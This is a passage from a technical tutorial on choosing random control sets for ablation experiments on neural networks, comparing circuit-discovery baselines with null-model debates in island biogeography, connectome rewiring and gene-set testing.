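| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Every random set with 1,000 or more edges touches all 156 components, so these sets all lead to the same statement. About 45% of the discovered circuits were this large, and their random counterparts lowered the pooled flip rate for random sets. This consistency is unrelated to finding a mechanism, so Mahale declined to report the pooled order as a finding.

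The fixed-size result is an average over pairs of circuits of the same size. More than half of those pairs are ten-edge circuits, and another 36% are circuits with 10,000 edges, where both flip rates are zero. The figures of 0.2746 and 0.4230 therefore mostly describe ten-edge circuits. Between 500 and 2,000 edges, discovered circuits were still less consistent than random ones, but a random set that touches every component is hardly a fair comparison there because it matches the discovered circuit in edges but not in components. A table of results by size is more informative than either average, and the same is true for ablation effects when a study tests circuits of several sizes.

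### Baselines that are too easy to beat

Controls of the right size can still be so weak that any plausible candidate would beat them. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied a copying task in which a model is given a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and has to predict D. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models using ACDC, an algorithm that removes edges one at a time if doing so barely changes the output. They compared each circuit with 100 random sets containing the same number of edges, and every circuit beat all of its random sets.

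That is 7,500 comparisons without a loss, which suggests that the baseline was very weak. The researchers drew the edges uniformly from the whole graph and did not require them to form connected paths. In the largest model, the circuits kept about 2.8% of the edges. A random set of that size has about a 1 in 45,000 chance of including any particular three-edge route from input to output. There are many routes, but a random set is unlikely to contain the ones that the task needs.

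The same study contains better evidence that the random sets were easy to beat. It also tested EAP-IG, which scores each edge separately by its estimated importance. In the four larger models, the top-scoring edges, matched in number to the ACDC circuits, recovered only 2–15% of the model's accuracy, compared with 79–99% for ACDC. If edges chosen for their importance do this badly, it is unsurprising that randomly chosen edges failed too. Controls made of random paths, like those of Shi and colleagues, would have been harder to beat.

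Random baselines can be stronger than this. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* found that ACDC's circuits in GPT-2 small did only about as well as random baselines on two tasks, including the two-names task. In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a study of a particle physics model, 8 of 200 random sets of six heads matched or beat the proposed circuit.

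A baseline can also be weak because most of the pool is inactive. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at each token. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with 98% probability. Ablating a circuit of 11 neurons cut this probability to about a fifth of its original value, while ablating 11 random neurons left it at 99.8% of that value.

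The circuit clearly affects the prediction, but comparing it with random neurons adds little evidence. At any one token, the chance that any of 11 random neurons is active is about 1%, and zeroing an inactive neuron changes nothing. The comparison therefore mostly shows that active neurons matter more than inactive ones. A better pool would contain only neurons that are active somewhere in the prompt, including the circuit's own.

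## What to hold fixed: the null model debate in ecology

Control sets of the right size can still differ from the candidate in other ways that might explain a gap in damage, so there is reason to match more than size. But a control set that matched the candidate in every property would be the candidate itself, and the test could never find a difference. Ecologists argued for decades about how much to match. Their data were lists of which species live on which islands, which are simpler than a neural network, so the effect of each choice is easier to see.

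### Birds that never share an island

In 1975 the ecologist Jared Diamond described pairs of bird species in the Bismarck Archipelago, near New Guinea, that never lived on the same island. Ecologists call this a checkerboard distribution. He argued that similar species exclude each other through competition, so only certain combinations can live together. He called these regularities assembly rules.

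Two rare species might also occupy different islands by chance. Connor and Simberloff (1979), in *The Assembly of Species Communities*, asked how many checkerboard pairs to expect without competition. They used tables with a row for each species, a column for each island, and a 1 wherever the species was present. The row total is the number of islands a species occupies, and the column total is the number of species on an island. They shuffled the 1s at random while keeping every row and column total the same. Many real tables looked much like the shuffled ones, so Connor and Simberloff concluded that nobody could infer assembly rules from such patterns.

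Diamond and Michael Gilpin replied in 1982 that this test was bound to miss competition. They argued that the totals already reflected some of competition's effects, and that the method could not detect even a perfect checkerboard, the most extreme pattern competition can produce. For some tables, the constraints were too tight to generate a null distribution. They also objected that competition should act mainly between species that live in similar ways, but the test diluted its effects by mixing those few pairs with all the others in the archipelago.

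### One table and four null models

A small invented example shows what the two sides disagreed about. Four species live on four islands:

| | Island 1 | Island 2 | Island 3 | Island 4 | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Species B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Species C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Species D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Column total | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

Four of the six pairs never meet: A and C, A and D, B and C, and B and D. To shuffle the table without changing any total, look for two species and two islands where each species lives on only one of the islands, and not the same one. Species B lives on island 2 but not island 3, and species C lives on island 3 but not island 2. Exchange them:

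| | Island 1 | Island 2 | Island 3 | Island 4 | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Species B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Species C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Species D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Column total | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

This is a checkerboard swap. Every total is the same as before, but now only two pairs never meet (A and D, B and C). For real tables, a computer makes thousands of random swaps and records the number of checkerboard pairs as it goes. Gotelli (2000), in *Null model analysis of species co-occurrence patterns*, made 1,000 swaps before recording any counts, so that the shuffled tables no longer resembled the original.

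With only four species, we can count every possible table instead. The p-value is the share of tables with at least four checkerboard pairs, and it depends on which totals stay fixed:

| Totals held fixed | Possible tables | Tables with at least four checkerboard pairs | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (only the eight 1s) | 12,870 | 42 | 0.003 |
| Row totals | 1,296 | 18 | 0.014 |
| Column totals | 1,296 | 42 | 0.032 |
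| Both | 90 | 18 | 0.20 |

The data and the statistic are the same in every row, but the result is significant under three of the nulls and not under the fourth. Fixing both totals leaves only 90 tables, and a fifth of them are as segregated as the original.

Some tables are the only ones with their row and column totals. For example, if species A lives on islands 1, 2 and 3, species B on islands 1 and 2, and species C only on island 1, no checkerboard swap is possible, so p is 1 whatever caused the pattern.

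### When the null contains the effect

Fixing the totals can hide competition even when many alternative tables exist. Suppose competitors have driven a species off half the islands it once occupied. This lowers its row total, and every shuffled table has the same lowered total. Colwell and Winkler (1984), in *A null model for null models in biogeography*, called this the Narcissus effect. The null model reflects the process it is supposed to exclude, so the real data look ordinary by comparison.

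The opposite error, which ecologists call the Jack Horner effect, occurs when a null is so crude that even random data look significant beside it. In *Research frontiers in null model analysis*, Gotelli (2001) explains that the Narcissus effect produces false negatives and the Jack Horner effect produces false positives.

Both errors are easier to make if "random" seems to have only one meaning. Colwell and Winkler, quoted in McClain (2007), described the null hypothesis as the claim that real patterns "do not differ from patterns generated by a particular model of the world". That model can be highly structured. Gotelli requires it to be random with respect to the mechanism under test, so a null model for competition may include common and rare species, or rich and poor islands, as long as species settle independently of one another.

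### How often each null goes wrong

Gotelli measured both kinds of error. Row and column totals can each be free, fixed exactly or fixed on average, which gives nine null models. Gotelli tried all nine on artificial tables in which species did not interact, so any significant result was a false positive. Their totals came from a real table of 17 finch species on 19 West Indian islands. Gotelli tested for unusually high or low values at the 5% level in each direction, so a sound null model should be rejected about 10% of the time.

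Gotelli used several statistics, including the number of checkerboard pairs and a measure called the C-score. For two species that occupy S₁ and S₂ islands and share Q of them, the C-score is:

(S₁ − Q)(S₂ − Q)

This counts the places where a checkerboard swap is possible between the two species, and the score for a table is the average over all pairs. In the example above, it is 2.67 before the swap and 2 afterwards. These are the false-positive rates for four of the nulls:

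| Totals held fixed | Checkerboard pairs | C-score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 72% | 76% |
| Column totals | 77% | 77% |
| Row totals | 7% | 8% |
| Both | 8% | 10% |

Keeping the row totals is by far the most important constraint, because some species are widespread and others rare. An analyst using a null that ignores this would mistake the resulting pattern for evidence of competition.

However, the result depends partly on how Gotelli made the artificial tables. Three of the four recipes kept each species' number of islands exactly as in the finch data, and the fourth scattered all the 1s at random. A false-positive rate of 76% is about what we would expect if the unconstrained null rejected almost every table from the first three recipes and about one in ten from the fourth. The experiment therefore shows that ignoring row totals is a serious mistake if species differ in how common they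 are for reasons unrelated to competition, but it can't show whether real bird species differ for such reasons. Molina and Stone (2020), in *Difficulties in benchmarking ecological null models*, go further and argue that the main benchmarking methods are not a sound guide to choosing a null.

Gotelli's test of power bears on Diamond and Gilpin's complaint about perfect checkerboards. It started from a table they had designed, with 20 species on 20 islands, in which 100 of the 190 species pairs never shared an island. Nearly every combination of null and statistic detected the pattern at p < 0.001. Gotelli then scrambled the table a little at a time. With both totals fixed, the C-score stayed significant until about half the cells had been rearranged, whereas the number of checkerboard pairs lost significance much sooner, because placing a species on one more island can destroy a perfect pair.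 So fixing both totals doesn't necessarily hide a strong pattern in a table of this size, although it does in the four-species example.

Fixing both the row and column totals makes some claims untestable. If competition limits how many species an island can hold, the column totals, which count the species on each island, should be unusually similar. Ecologists measure this with the variance ratio, which compares the variation in species numbers between islands with the variation expected if species were independent. The ratio depends only on the row and column totals, so when both are fixed, every shuffled table has the same ratio as the real one. A test of this claim has to let the column totals vary.

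The results for the real finches depended heavily on these choices. There were 91 checkerboard pairs. The null with no fixed totals predicted 71 (p = 0.001), which looks like good evidence of competition, but the null with both totals fixed predicted 89 (p = 0.24). The C-score, by contrast, was significantly high with both totals fixed (3.79, against an expected 2.75) but far below the 7.21 expected with neither fixed. The unconstrained null therefore made the finches look segregated on one measure and aggregated on the other. We would expect both results from a table with many rare species, which seldom share an island and also have low C-scores. Gotelli concluded that the finches shared islands less than expected, but that perfect checkerboards were no more common than expected.

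Later work mostly confirms the trade-off. In *Statistical challenges in null model analysis*, Gotelli and Ulrich (2012) discuss nestedness, the tendency for species on poor islands to be a subset of those on rich ones. Most real tables are significantly nested when compared with a null model that fixes nothing, but only about 10% are when the null model fixes both totals. Gotelli and Ulrich prefer to guard against false positives, partly because ecological data usually come from observation rather than controlled experiments. This reason is weaker for ablations, since researchers intervene on the network directly and can run as many controls as their resources allow.

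Strona, Ulrich and Gotelli (2018), in *Bi-dimensional null model analysis of presence-absence binary matrices*, avoid choosing a single null. Their algorithm lets the row and column totals drift from the originals by a set amount, measured for rows as:

M = average of |original total − shuffled total| / original total

They repeat the test over a grid of row and column mismatches and map where the pattern is significant. A result that holds across most of the map doesn't depend on a debatable choice of constraint.

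Gotelli and McCabe (2002), in *Species co-occurrence*, tested 96 published tables against a null they considered realistic and found the tables highly non-random in the ways Diamond had predicted. This supports Diamond's pattern more than his explanation, competition, because a simulation without competition can also produce segregated species if they spread only short distances, as Gotelli and Ulrich point out. Rejecting a null rules out the processes it contains, but competition may not be the only process left.

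### From islands to neurons

The same questions arise for networks. Therianos (2026), in *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome*, used the connectome, or complete wiring diagram, of a fruit fly larva's brain to find out which properties depend on the exact wiring and which would appear in any network with similar overall statistics. Therianos simulated a core of 2,825 neurons joined by 109,438 connections. The simulation used the number of synapses as the strength of each connection and involved no training or fitting.

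Therianos made comparison networks by taking two connections at a time, such as neuron a to neuron b and c to d, and rewiring them to run from a to d and from c to b. This is a checkerboard swap in the table of which neuron connects to which. It preserves the number of connections into and out of every neuron. Each connection's strength stays with the sending neuron, so the swap also preserves each neuron's total outgoing strength. A stricter version allowed swaps only within groups, which kept the number of connections between any two of 18 cell classes the same.

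Therianos then fed random signals into the core through a small set of input neurons and measured what share of the core became active:

| Network | Share of core active |
|---|---|
| Real wiring | 19.9% |
| Rewired, same connection counts, outgoing strengths and links between cell classes | 39.2% |
| Rewired, same connection counts and outgoing strengths | 66.8% |
| Random weights, same number of neurons and connections | 100% |

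The real wiring keeps 80% of the core quiet compared with random weights. But a third of the core is also quiet in networks that share only the real network's connection counts and outgoing strengths, so that part of the effect doesn't depend on the exact wiring. The links between cell classes account for another 28 percentage points, and the remaining 19 points depend on finer wiring within the classes.

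If a null model matches too few properties of the real network, a nuisance property (one that affects the result but is not part of the claim) can produce the effect. The rewired networks kept each neuron's total outgoing strength but not its total incoming strength. When Therianos restored the incoming strengths in a rewired network, about 37% of the difference in confinement came back, although the activity did not follow the same route. Anyone who compared the real brain only with the original rewired networks would have attributed that 37% to the placement of connections.

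Matching too much removes the effect or guarantees that the controls will reproduce it. Therianos also measured how strongly the network can amplify a signal in one step, relative to its long-run growth. The ratio was 1.325 for the real wiring and averaged 1.309 for the rewired networks, compared with 2.079 for random weights. Some of the agreement between the real and rewired networks is forced, because rewiring keeps the outgoing strengths fixed and these help set an upper limit on one-step amplification. The match is therefore weaker evidence that connection counts and strengths explain the brain's modest amplification. Therianos acknowledges that the match is partly true by definition, which is a form of the Narcissus effect.

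### A claim withdrawn

Rewired networks are also the wrong comparison for some claims. An earlier analysis suggested that the lateral horn, a group of 201 neurons involved in smell, had an unusual place in the network's dominant patterns of activity (its leading eigenvectors). Its share of the most dominant pattern was 18.8 standard deviations from the average in the rewired networks, an enormous effect by ordinary standards.

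Therianos then drew 1,000 random sets of 201 neurons from the same brain and compared each of them with the rewired networks in the same way. For the most dominant pattern, 5% of these sets were more than 42 standard deviations from the rewired average. The lateral horn also fell short of the random sets' 95th percentile when the analysis covered the leading two, four or eight patterns. With 16 patterns it just exceeded that threshold, at 7.8 standard deviations against 6.9. But 36% of the random sets were also extreme compared with the rewired networks, and Therianos withdrew the claim.

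Comparison with the rewired networks showed that the lateral horn's share depends on the wiring, but not that the lateral horn differs from other groups of neurons, because rewiring changes the shares of many groups at once. The mushroom body, the insect's learning centre, stood out against both rewired networks and random sets of neurons on a related measure of which neurons drive the leading patterns. It had 44% of the total for the top four patterns, compared with an average of 21% and a maximum of 32% in the rewired networks, and only 4.7% of random sets of its size were as extreme.

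### Choosing what to match

A usable rule follows from these cases: hold fixed what the claim does not assert, and leave free what it does.

| Claim | Hold fixed | Leave free |
|---|---|---|
| Species avoid one another | How many islands each species occupies and how many species each island has | Which species live together |
| Competition limits how many species an island can hold | How many islands each species occupies | How many species each island has |
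| The exact wiring confines activity | The number and strength of each neuron's connections | Which neurons connect to which |
| This region has a special role in the network | The wiring and the number of neurons in the set | Which neurons are in the set |
| Heads that focus on a few earlier sentences matter more than other heads | The number of heads and their layers | How concentrated their attention is |

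The last claim underlies the "receiver heads" in *Thought Anchors*. If a tester chose control heads whose attention was just as concentrated, the controls would be receiver heads too. Ablating them might do as much damage as ablating the original heads, even if concentrated attention was what made the heads important. Those controls would be right, though, for testing a claim about one particular group of receiver heads.

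In a language model, the usual properties to match on are layer, component type and activation size, but the rule does not settle every case. A head's large output might be an accident of scale or part of how the head does its job, just as a bird's rarity might be due to its habitat or to its competitors. In such cases, the tester can run the comparison with and without matching on that property. If the candidate stands out only without matching, the property may explain the result, but the comparison doesn't show whether the property is a nuisance or part of the mechanism.

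Tight matching also reduces the number of possible control sets, which limits how small the p-value can be. The tester should therefore count the eligible sets before running ablations.

Testers who run several nulls may be tempted to report only the favourable one, and Gotelli accepted that risk in recommending the practice. The null with the most constraints is not always the hardest to beat, since the finches' high C-score was significant when both totals were fixed but not when neither was. It is safest to choose the main null based on the wording of the claim, before seeing the results, and to report the others beside it.

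## Matching control sets on layer, component type and activation size

Gene length is a simple example of a nuisance property in gene-set testing. RNA sequencing measures a gene's activity by counting the RNA fragments, or reads, that come from it, and a long gene produces more reads than a short one with the same activity. Young, Wakefield and colleagues (2010) warned in *Gene ontology analysis for RNA-seq* that analysis methods from an older technology don't allow for this and can give biased results.

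Suppose a long gene produces 400 reads, and an equally active gene a quarter of its length produces 100. Counting noise is roughly the square root of the count, or about 20 reads for the long gene and 10 for the short one. If both genes become 20% more active, the long gene gains 80 reads, which is four times its noise, while the short gene gains 20, which is twice its noise. The long gene is therefore more likely to be listed as differentially expressed. The usual enrichment test treats every gene as equally likely to be listed, so a set with many long genes can look enriched whatever its function.

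Young and colleagues' solution was GOseq. *Functional Enrichment Analysis of Regulatory Elements*, a 2022 review, explains that GOseq estimates how a gene's chance of entering the list depends on its length, then computes the p-value from a distribution in which genes have unequal chances. *Length Bias Correction in Gene Ontology Enrichment Analysis Using Logistic Regression* (Mi, Di and colleagues, 2012) instead added length as a variable in a regression.

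The effect of ablating a component can depend on its layer, its type and the size of its output, regardless of its role in the task. Circuit researchers mostly deal with these nuisance properties by matching the control sets to the candidate set on them.

### Layer

A component in an early layer feeds every later layer, so ablating it can disturb more of the computation than ablating a late one. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* matches on layer by counting the candidate's heads in each layer and drawing the same number at random from that layer's non-candidate heads.

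The study also ablates every head in the candidate's layers, to find the most damage that ablating heads there could do. Later in training, in the small model with the probe task, zeroing the same four first-layer heads cut probe accuracy from 84.3% to 15.1%. Zeroing all 16 heads in the layer cut it to 12.9%, so the other 12 contribute little to this task. Language-modelling loss rose from 1.71 to 1.82 with the four heads zeroed, and to 3.96 with all 16 zeroed.

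Ablating layer-matched controls can also reduce accuracy considerably. The study tested induction (continuing a repeated sequence) in a model the size of GPT-2 small. Ablating six selected heads cut accuracy from 16.1% to 0.85%, and ablating six layer-matched heads cut it to 10.6%. The loss from the layer-matched heads was more than a third of the loss from the selected heads.

Sometimes other heads in a layer do the same job as the candidate, and matching on layer then removes part of the effect under test. This may have happened in OLMoE, a model that sends each token through a few of its many "expert" blocks. Ablating four induction heads cut accuracy from 4.80% to zero, but ablating four layer-matched heads also cut it, to 1.30%. The study's explanation is that these layers contain many heads with similar behaviour. This fits another of its experiments, in which the candidate set also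 included heads with weaker induction patterns, so the controls could not contain them. Nine control draws in that experiment left accuracy between 3.85% and 15.60%.

A single control set can be very misleading. For Pythia 1B, the study first ablated one layer-matched control set, and accuracy on the induction task rose from 4.05% to 36.05%. Eight further control sets averaged 8.02%, with a standard deviation of 8.20 points and a range from 0.65% to 28.30%. Follow-up experiments did not explain why removing these heads helps. Because baseline accuracy is 4.05%, ablating the candidate heads can lower it by at most 4.05 points. A comparison with the first control set would therefore have shown a gap of 36 points, 32 of them due to the control. The control set that left accuracy at 0.65% lowered it by 3.40 of the possible 4.05 points.

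*Spectral Probe-Circuits* concludes that one control draw is enough if its effect is small and in the expected direction, and recommends at least five draws otherwise. But a single draw can't show whether the typical effect is small. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, a companion study, contains a counterexample. In Pythia, ablating the five heads selected for the succession task (naming the next item in a series) cut accuracy by 38 points, while ablating the first layer-matched control cut it by only 3.4. Over ten control draws, the average loss was 21.0 points, with a standard deviation of 29.5. The most damaging control cut accuracy by 73 points, and the mildest raised it by one. Since at least one of the ten controls did more damage than the selected heads, the p-value can't be below 2/11, or about 0.18.

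The companion study discusses this result together with sets concentrated in the first layer, where it says that removing any five heads is destructive. That explanation fits OLMo, whose selected heads and controls are all in the first layer, but it fits Pythia less well because none of Pythia's five selected heads is there. A few very destructive draws among many harmless ones would produce the same average and spread.

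### Components whose loss breaks the whole model

Such disasters can come from a single component. Suppose that one of GPT-2 small's 144 heads is critical, meaning that the model fails at nearly everything without it. A random set of five heads contains it with probability 5/144, or 3.5%. A tester who draws one control set will almost certainly miss it. A tester who draws ten has about a 30% chance of including it at least once:

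1 − (1 − 5/144)¹⁰ ≈ 0.30

Suppose ablation lowers accuracy by 70 points for any set containing the critical head, by 20 points for a candidate set without that head, and by nothing for other random sets. With ten controls, the average control loss is zero 70% of the time and at least 7 points otherwise, so two testers following the same procedure could report quite different baselines. With 1,000 controls, the average is near 2.4 points. About 35 of the controls lower accuracy more than the candidate does, so p is about 0.036. Calculating p from the mean and standard deviation, assuming a normal distribution, would give about 0.085. When losses are this uneven, ranking the candidate among many controls is more reliable than using the mean or standard deviation.

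Matching on layer changes the odds that a control set includes the critical head. If that head is in the first layer and the candidate has no heads there, a layer-matched control can never include it. If all five of the candidate's heads are in the first layer, controls drawn from the full layer of 12 include it 42% of the time. OLMo has 16 heads per layer, so excluding the five selected heads left 11 for the controls. A critical head among those 11 would appear in 45% of control sets. In OLMoE, two of the five selected heads are in the first layer. Ablating the selected heads reduced succession performance by under 2 points, while ablating the controls reduced it by 21.3 on average, with a standard deviation of 31.7.

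The previous-token heads that *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* prefers in these cases can have this problem too. Two of the four strongest previous-token heads that *Spectral Probe-Circuits* lists for OLMo are in the first layer.

*Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* shows how one critical component can reverse a conclusion. The study removed whole layers from Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has 6 ordinary attention layers and 18 layers with a cheaper substitute for attention. It measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the language-modelling loss, so lower is better. These were the results:

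| Layers removed | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 7.6 |
| The 6 attention layers | 625 |
| 6 random layers, mean of five draws | 41,154 |
| The one random draw that included the first layer | 204,370 |
| The other four random draws, mean | 350 |

Removing the attention layers looks 66 times less harmful than removing random layers when the random result is averaged over all five draws, though the study includes a warning about the high variance. One of those draws removed the first layer, and removing the attention layers did more damage than the average of the other four. The first layer is not an attention layer, so the targeted removal could never include it, but a random set of six layers includes it a quarter of the time. The chance that at least one of five draws would include it was 76%.

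Perplexity makes the problem worse because it grows exponentially with the loss. The loss is 6.44 for the attention layers and averages at most 7.1 over the five random draws. Converted to perplexities, these losses differ by a factor of about two instead of 66.

Ablating components one at a time before drawing controls therefore helps, because it shows which ones are critical. If the candidate contains no critical components, the tester can report the comparison with and without the control sets that contain them. If the candidate contains one, the fairest controls contain it too, and the comparison then tests whether the candidate's remaining components matter. A tester who cannot do these extra runs should at least report every control result, or the median and range, alongside the mean.

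### Component type

Attention heads and MLP blocks do different work and differ greatly in size, so a control with the wrong mix can do more or less damage for that reason alone. Testers usually draw as many components of each type as the candidate has, as Li and Subramani did. For MLP blocks, this conflicts with layer matching. GPT-2 small has one MLP block in each layer, so if a candidate includes the first-layer block, a control matched on both layer and type must include the same block. The tester can take an MLP block from a neighbouring layer instead, divide the blocks into neurons, or keep the block in every control and test only the heads.

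Types also matter within these components. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for what they call keystone neurons. A "neuron" here is a row or column of any of the main weight matrices, including the four in attention (queries, keys, values and outputs) and the two in each MLP block. They ran a model on four prompts, on general knowledge, maths, programming and a non-English language, and kept the neurons that were among the most active in their own matrix on all four. Then they zeroed a growing share of the top-ranked neurons until performance collapsed.

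In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, zeroing 90 of about 1.2 million neurons cut accuracy to zero on all four benchmarks. Guessing would score 25% on the benchmark with four-option questions, so the model had apparently stopped producing usable answers. The researchers had to remove about 144,000 randomly chosen neurons, 1,600 times as many, to get the same result.

Ji and colleagues ran several controls with the same number of neurons as the keystone set. The module-aware control took all its neurons from one kind of weight matrix at a time. The high-norm control took the neurons with the largest weights. These are the results on a set of competition maths problems for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 1,077 keystone neurons:

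| Neurons zeroed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 74.8% |
| Random, from all types | 68.8% |
| Random, attention keys only | 62.8% |
| Random, attention values only | 69.2% |
| Random, MLP up-projection only | 76.4% |
| Largest weights | 10.8% |
| Keystone | 0% |

Component type makes some difference, with random key neurons doing the most damage of any type, but the size of the weights matters far more. Zeroing the neurons with the largest weights (the high-norm control) removes 86% of the model's accuracy, compared with 8% for ordinary random neurons. With only the random control, the keystone neurons would have looked far more exceptional than they are, at least in this model. The high-norm control did less damage in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where it cut accuracy on the same problems from 49.6% to 29.5%.

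Each of these controls addresses a single property. The module-aware sets come from only one component type, so they don't reproduce the keystone set's mix of types. The high-norm sets match the size of the weights, not the activations. Ji and colleagues conclude that keystone neurons are "not an arbitrary high-activation subset". To support that, they would need controls of other equally active neurons, such as those highly active on one of the four prompts but not on all of them.

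Their result is also a warning for anyone studying a particular task at the neuron level. A random set of 90 neurons has less than a 1% chance of containing any of Llama's 90 keystone neurons, but a method that ranks neurons by activity is much more likely to include some. Ablating the resulting "circuit" would then do far more damage than ablating random sets on almost any task.

### Activation size

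Removing a large vector from the residual stream changes the model's state more than removing a small one. If a method selects components with large outputs, ablating the candidate set may therefore do more damage than ablating random sets just because the intervention is bigger.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*. (They are a different team from the one that studied the two-names task.) They asked whether a model uses the same internal concepts when it writes out its reasoning as when it answers immediately. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites a residual-stream vector as a sum of a few features, each with a direction and a strength. The candidate set C was the features active at the answer position both with and without written reasoning. They ablated C while the model answered immediately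 and measured how far the probability of its answer fell.

If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction dᵢ, ablating a set S removes this vector from the residual stream:

v(S) = Σ aᵢdᵢ, summed over the features in S

The length of v(S), written ‖v(S)‖, is the size of the intervention. The researchers built each norm-matched control in these steps:

1. Compute the length of v(C), the vector removed with the candidate set.
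2. List the features that are active only when the model answers immediately.
3. Put them in random order and add them to the control set R one at a time, recomputing v(R) each time.
4. Stop when the length of v(R) is within a chosen tolerance τ of the target, so that |‖v(R)‖ − ‖v(C)‖| ≤ τ‖v(C)‖.
5. Ablate R and measure the fall in probability.

This procedure doesn't fix the number of features in a control set. Suppose the candidate has three features of strength 6, 6 and 3, whose directions are orthogonal unit vectors. The removed vector has length √(36 + 36 + 9) = 9. Matching that length with control features of strength 3 takes nine features if their directions are also orthogonal unit vectors, but only three if they all point the same way. The researchers therefore also ran controls with the same number of features as the candidate.

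On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the average falls in probability were:

| Model | Shared features | Norm-matched control | Strongest features, same number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.94 | 0.14 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.37 |

In Qwen and Gemma, the size of the removed vector clearly doesn't explain the result. The paper describes the control effects as near zero throughout, but in Llama the norm-matched control did almost half as much damage as the candidate.

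In the last column, Wang and colleagues treat the strongest features as an upper bound, and they find it notable that shared features come so close without being selected for strength. However, the two sets may largely overlap. On a logic benchmark, 61% of the features active in Llama in either condition were shared, so shared features outnumbered those available for controls by about 1.6 to 1. At that ratio, at least a third of the strongest features must also be shared. There would also be too few unshared features to match the shared ones in number, and if the unshared features are weak, too few to reach the target length. A control that runs out of features does less damage partly because it is smaller.

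Activation size can also vary across tokens. A feature that is active on 1% of tokens with strength 10 has the same average activation as one that is always active with strength 0.1, but ablating them has different effects. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, therefore matched on both how often a feature is active and its mean strength when active. Matching on frequency also avoids the problem with the children's-story model, where random neurons were almost always inactive.

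Researchers pushed Llama-3.3-70B off topic by adding an unrelated feature, such as one for body positions, to its residual stream at every token. The model sometimes interrupted itself with a phrase like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question, which it did successfully in 3.8% of responses. When the researchers zeroed 26 features associated with self-correction, the rate fell to 2.8%. They also zeroed three random sets of 26 matched features, using the same prompts and random seeds, and the rate was 4.2%.

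The comparison supports the researchers' claim that these features contribute to self-correction, but less strongly than it seems. With three control sets, a rank-based p-value can't go below 1/4. The researchers also measured activation frequency and strength on ordinary text, but ran the ablations while pushing the model off topic. The 26 features were 4.4 times as active during off-topic passages as in responses without self-correction. Random features that matched them on ordinary text may not have become more active in the same way, in which case ablating them removed less activation. A better control would match features using measurements from the same off-topic runs.

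### How many control sets are left

Matching on layer alone can leave very few controls. Suppose all five heads of a candidate are in one layer of GPT-2 small. That layer has 12 heads, so a control with no overlap must take five of the remaining seven, and there are only 21 ways to do that:

7! / (5! × 2!) = 21

If the candidate is counted among the draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/22, or about 0.045, so the candidate can pass at the 0.05 level only by doing more damage than every control. The 21 controls also overlap heavily, since any two share at least three heads. A candidate with six heads in the layer has only one control, and a candidate with seven has none.

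The difficulty depends on how the candidate's heads are spread:

| Layers of the five heads | Controls with no overlap | All layer-matched sets |
|---|---|---|
| All in one layer | 21 | 792 |
| Three in one, two in another | 3,780 | 14,520 |
| One in each of five layers | 161,051 | 248,832 |

The last column includes the candidate itself and sets that share heads with it. A valid p-value requires this larger pool. If all five of the candidate's heads are in one layer, the tester can ablate all 792 sets, and the smallest possible p-value is 1/792, or about 0.001. The no-overlap rule therefore causes much of the shortage.

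Matching on several properties at once leaves far fewer control sets. Suppose the tester also sorts the 12 heads of a layer into thirds by output size, and the candidate is three of the four heads in the top third. Only four sets of three heads match, including the candidate itself, so the p-value can't be below 0.25 however much damage ablating the candidate does.

One solution is to match less exactly. If controls for the five-head candidate can also come from the layers immediately before and after it, there are 31 heads to draw from, which give 169,911 controls that share no heads with the candidate. Some difference between layers remains, however, and it matters most near the first layer. Another solution is to adjust for the property instead of matching on it, as Mi and colleagues do. The tester ablates many random sets that vary in output size, fits a curve that predicts damage from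 size, and checks whether ablating the candidate does more damage than the curve predicts. This uses all the control sets, but the result depends on the shape of the curve, and the prediction is unreliable if few random sets have outputs as large as the candidate's.

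## Comparing with the circuits of other tasks

Ablating a circuit can harm a task more than ablating any well-matched random set, even if the circuit isn't specific to that task, because the model may need the same components for everything. The keystone neurons that Ji and colleagues found are an extreme case. They aren't a maths circuit, because the model fails at everything else without them too. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, raised this objection to an earlier claim that language models have a "core linguistic region". Zeroing the region's weights harmed performance in many languages, but the earlier researchers had not checked whether the harm was specific to language.

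To find out, a tester can ablate the circuits that the same method finds for other tasks.

### Measuring specificity

Li and Subramani ran this comparison on six tasks: two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the two-names task, a multiple-choice question about colours, and an easy and a hard set of multiple-choice science questions. They used five models: Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with and without instruction tuning, and Qwen3 4B. For each task, they used 1,000 prompts to find the circuit and 200 others to measure accuracy.

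The researchers scored components with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP. Both estimate how much the log-probability of the right answer would change if a component's output came from an altered prompt with a different answer. EAP-IG multiplies the difference between the two outputs by a gradient averaged over several points between the two prompts. RelP uses the same product but computes the gradient by different rules. A task's circuit was every component that ranked in the top 10% for at least half of the prompts. The researchers did this once with heads and MLP blocks as the components, and once with single MLP neurons.

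They then compared each circuit C with a random set R from outside it, matched in number and component type:

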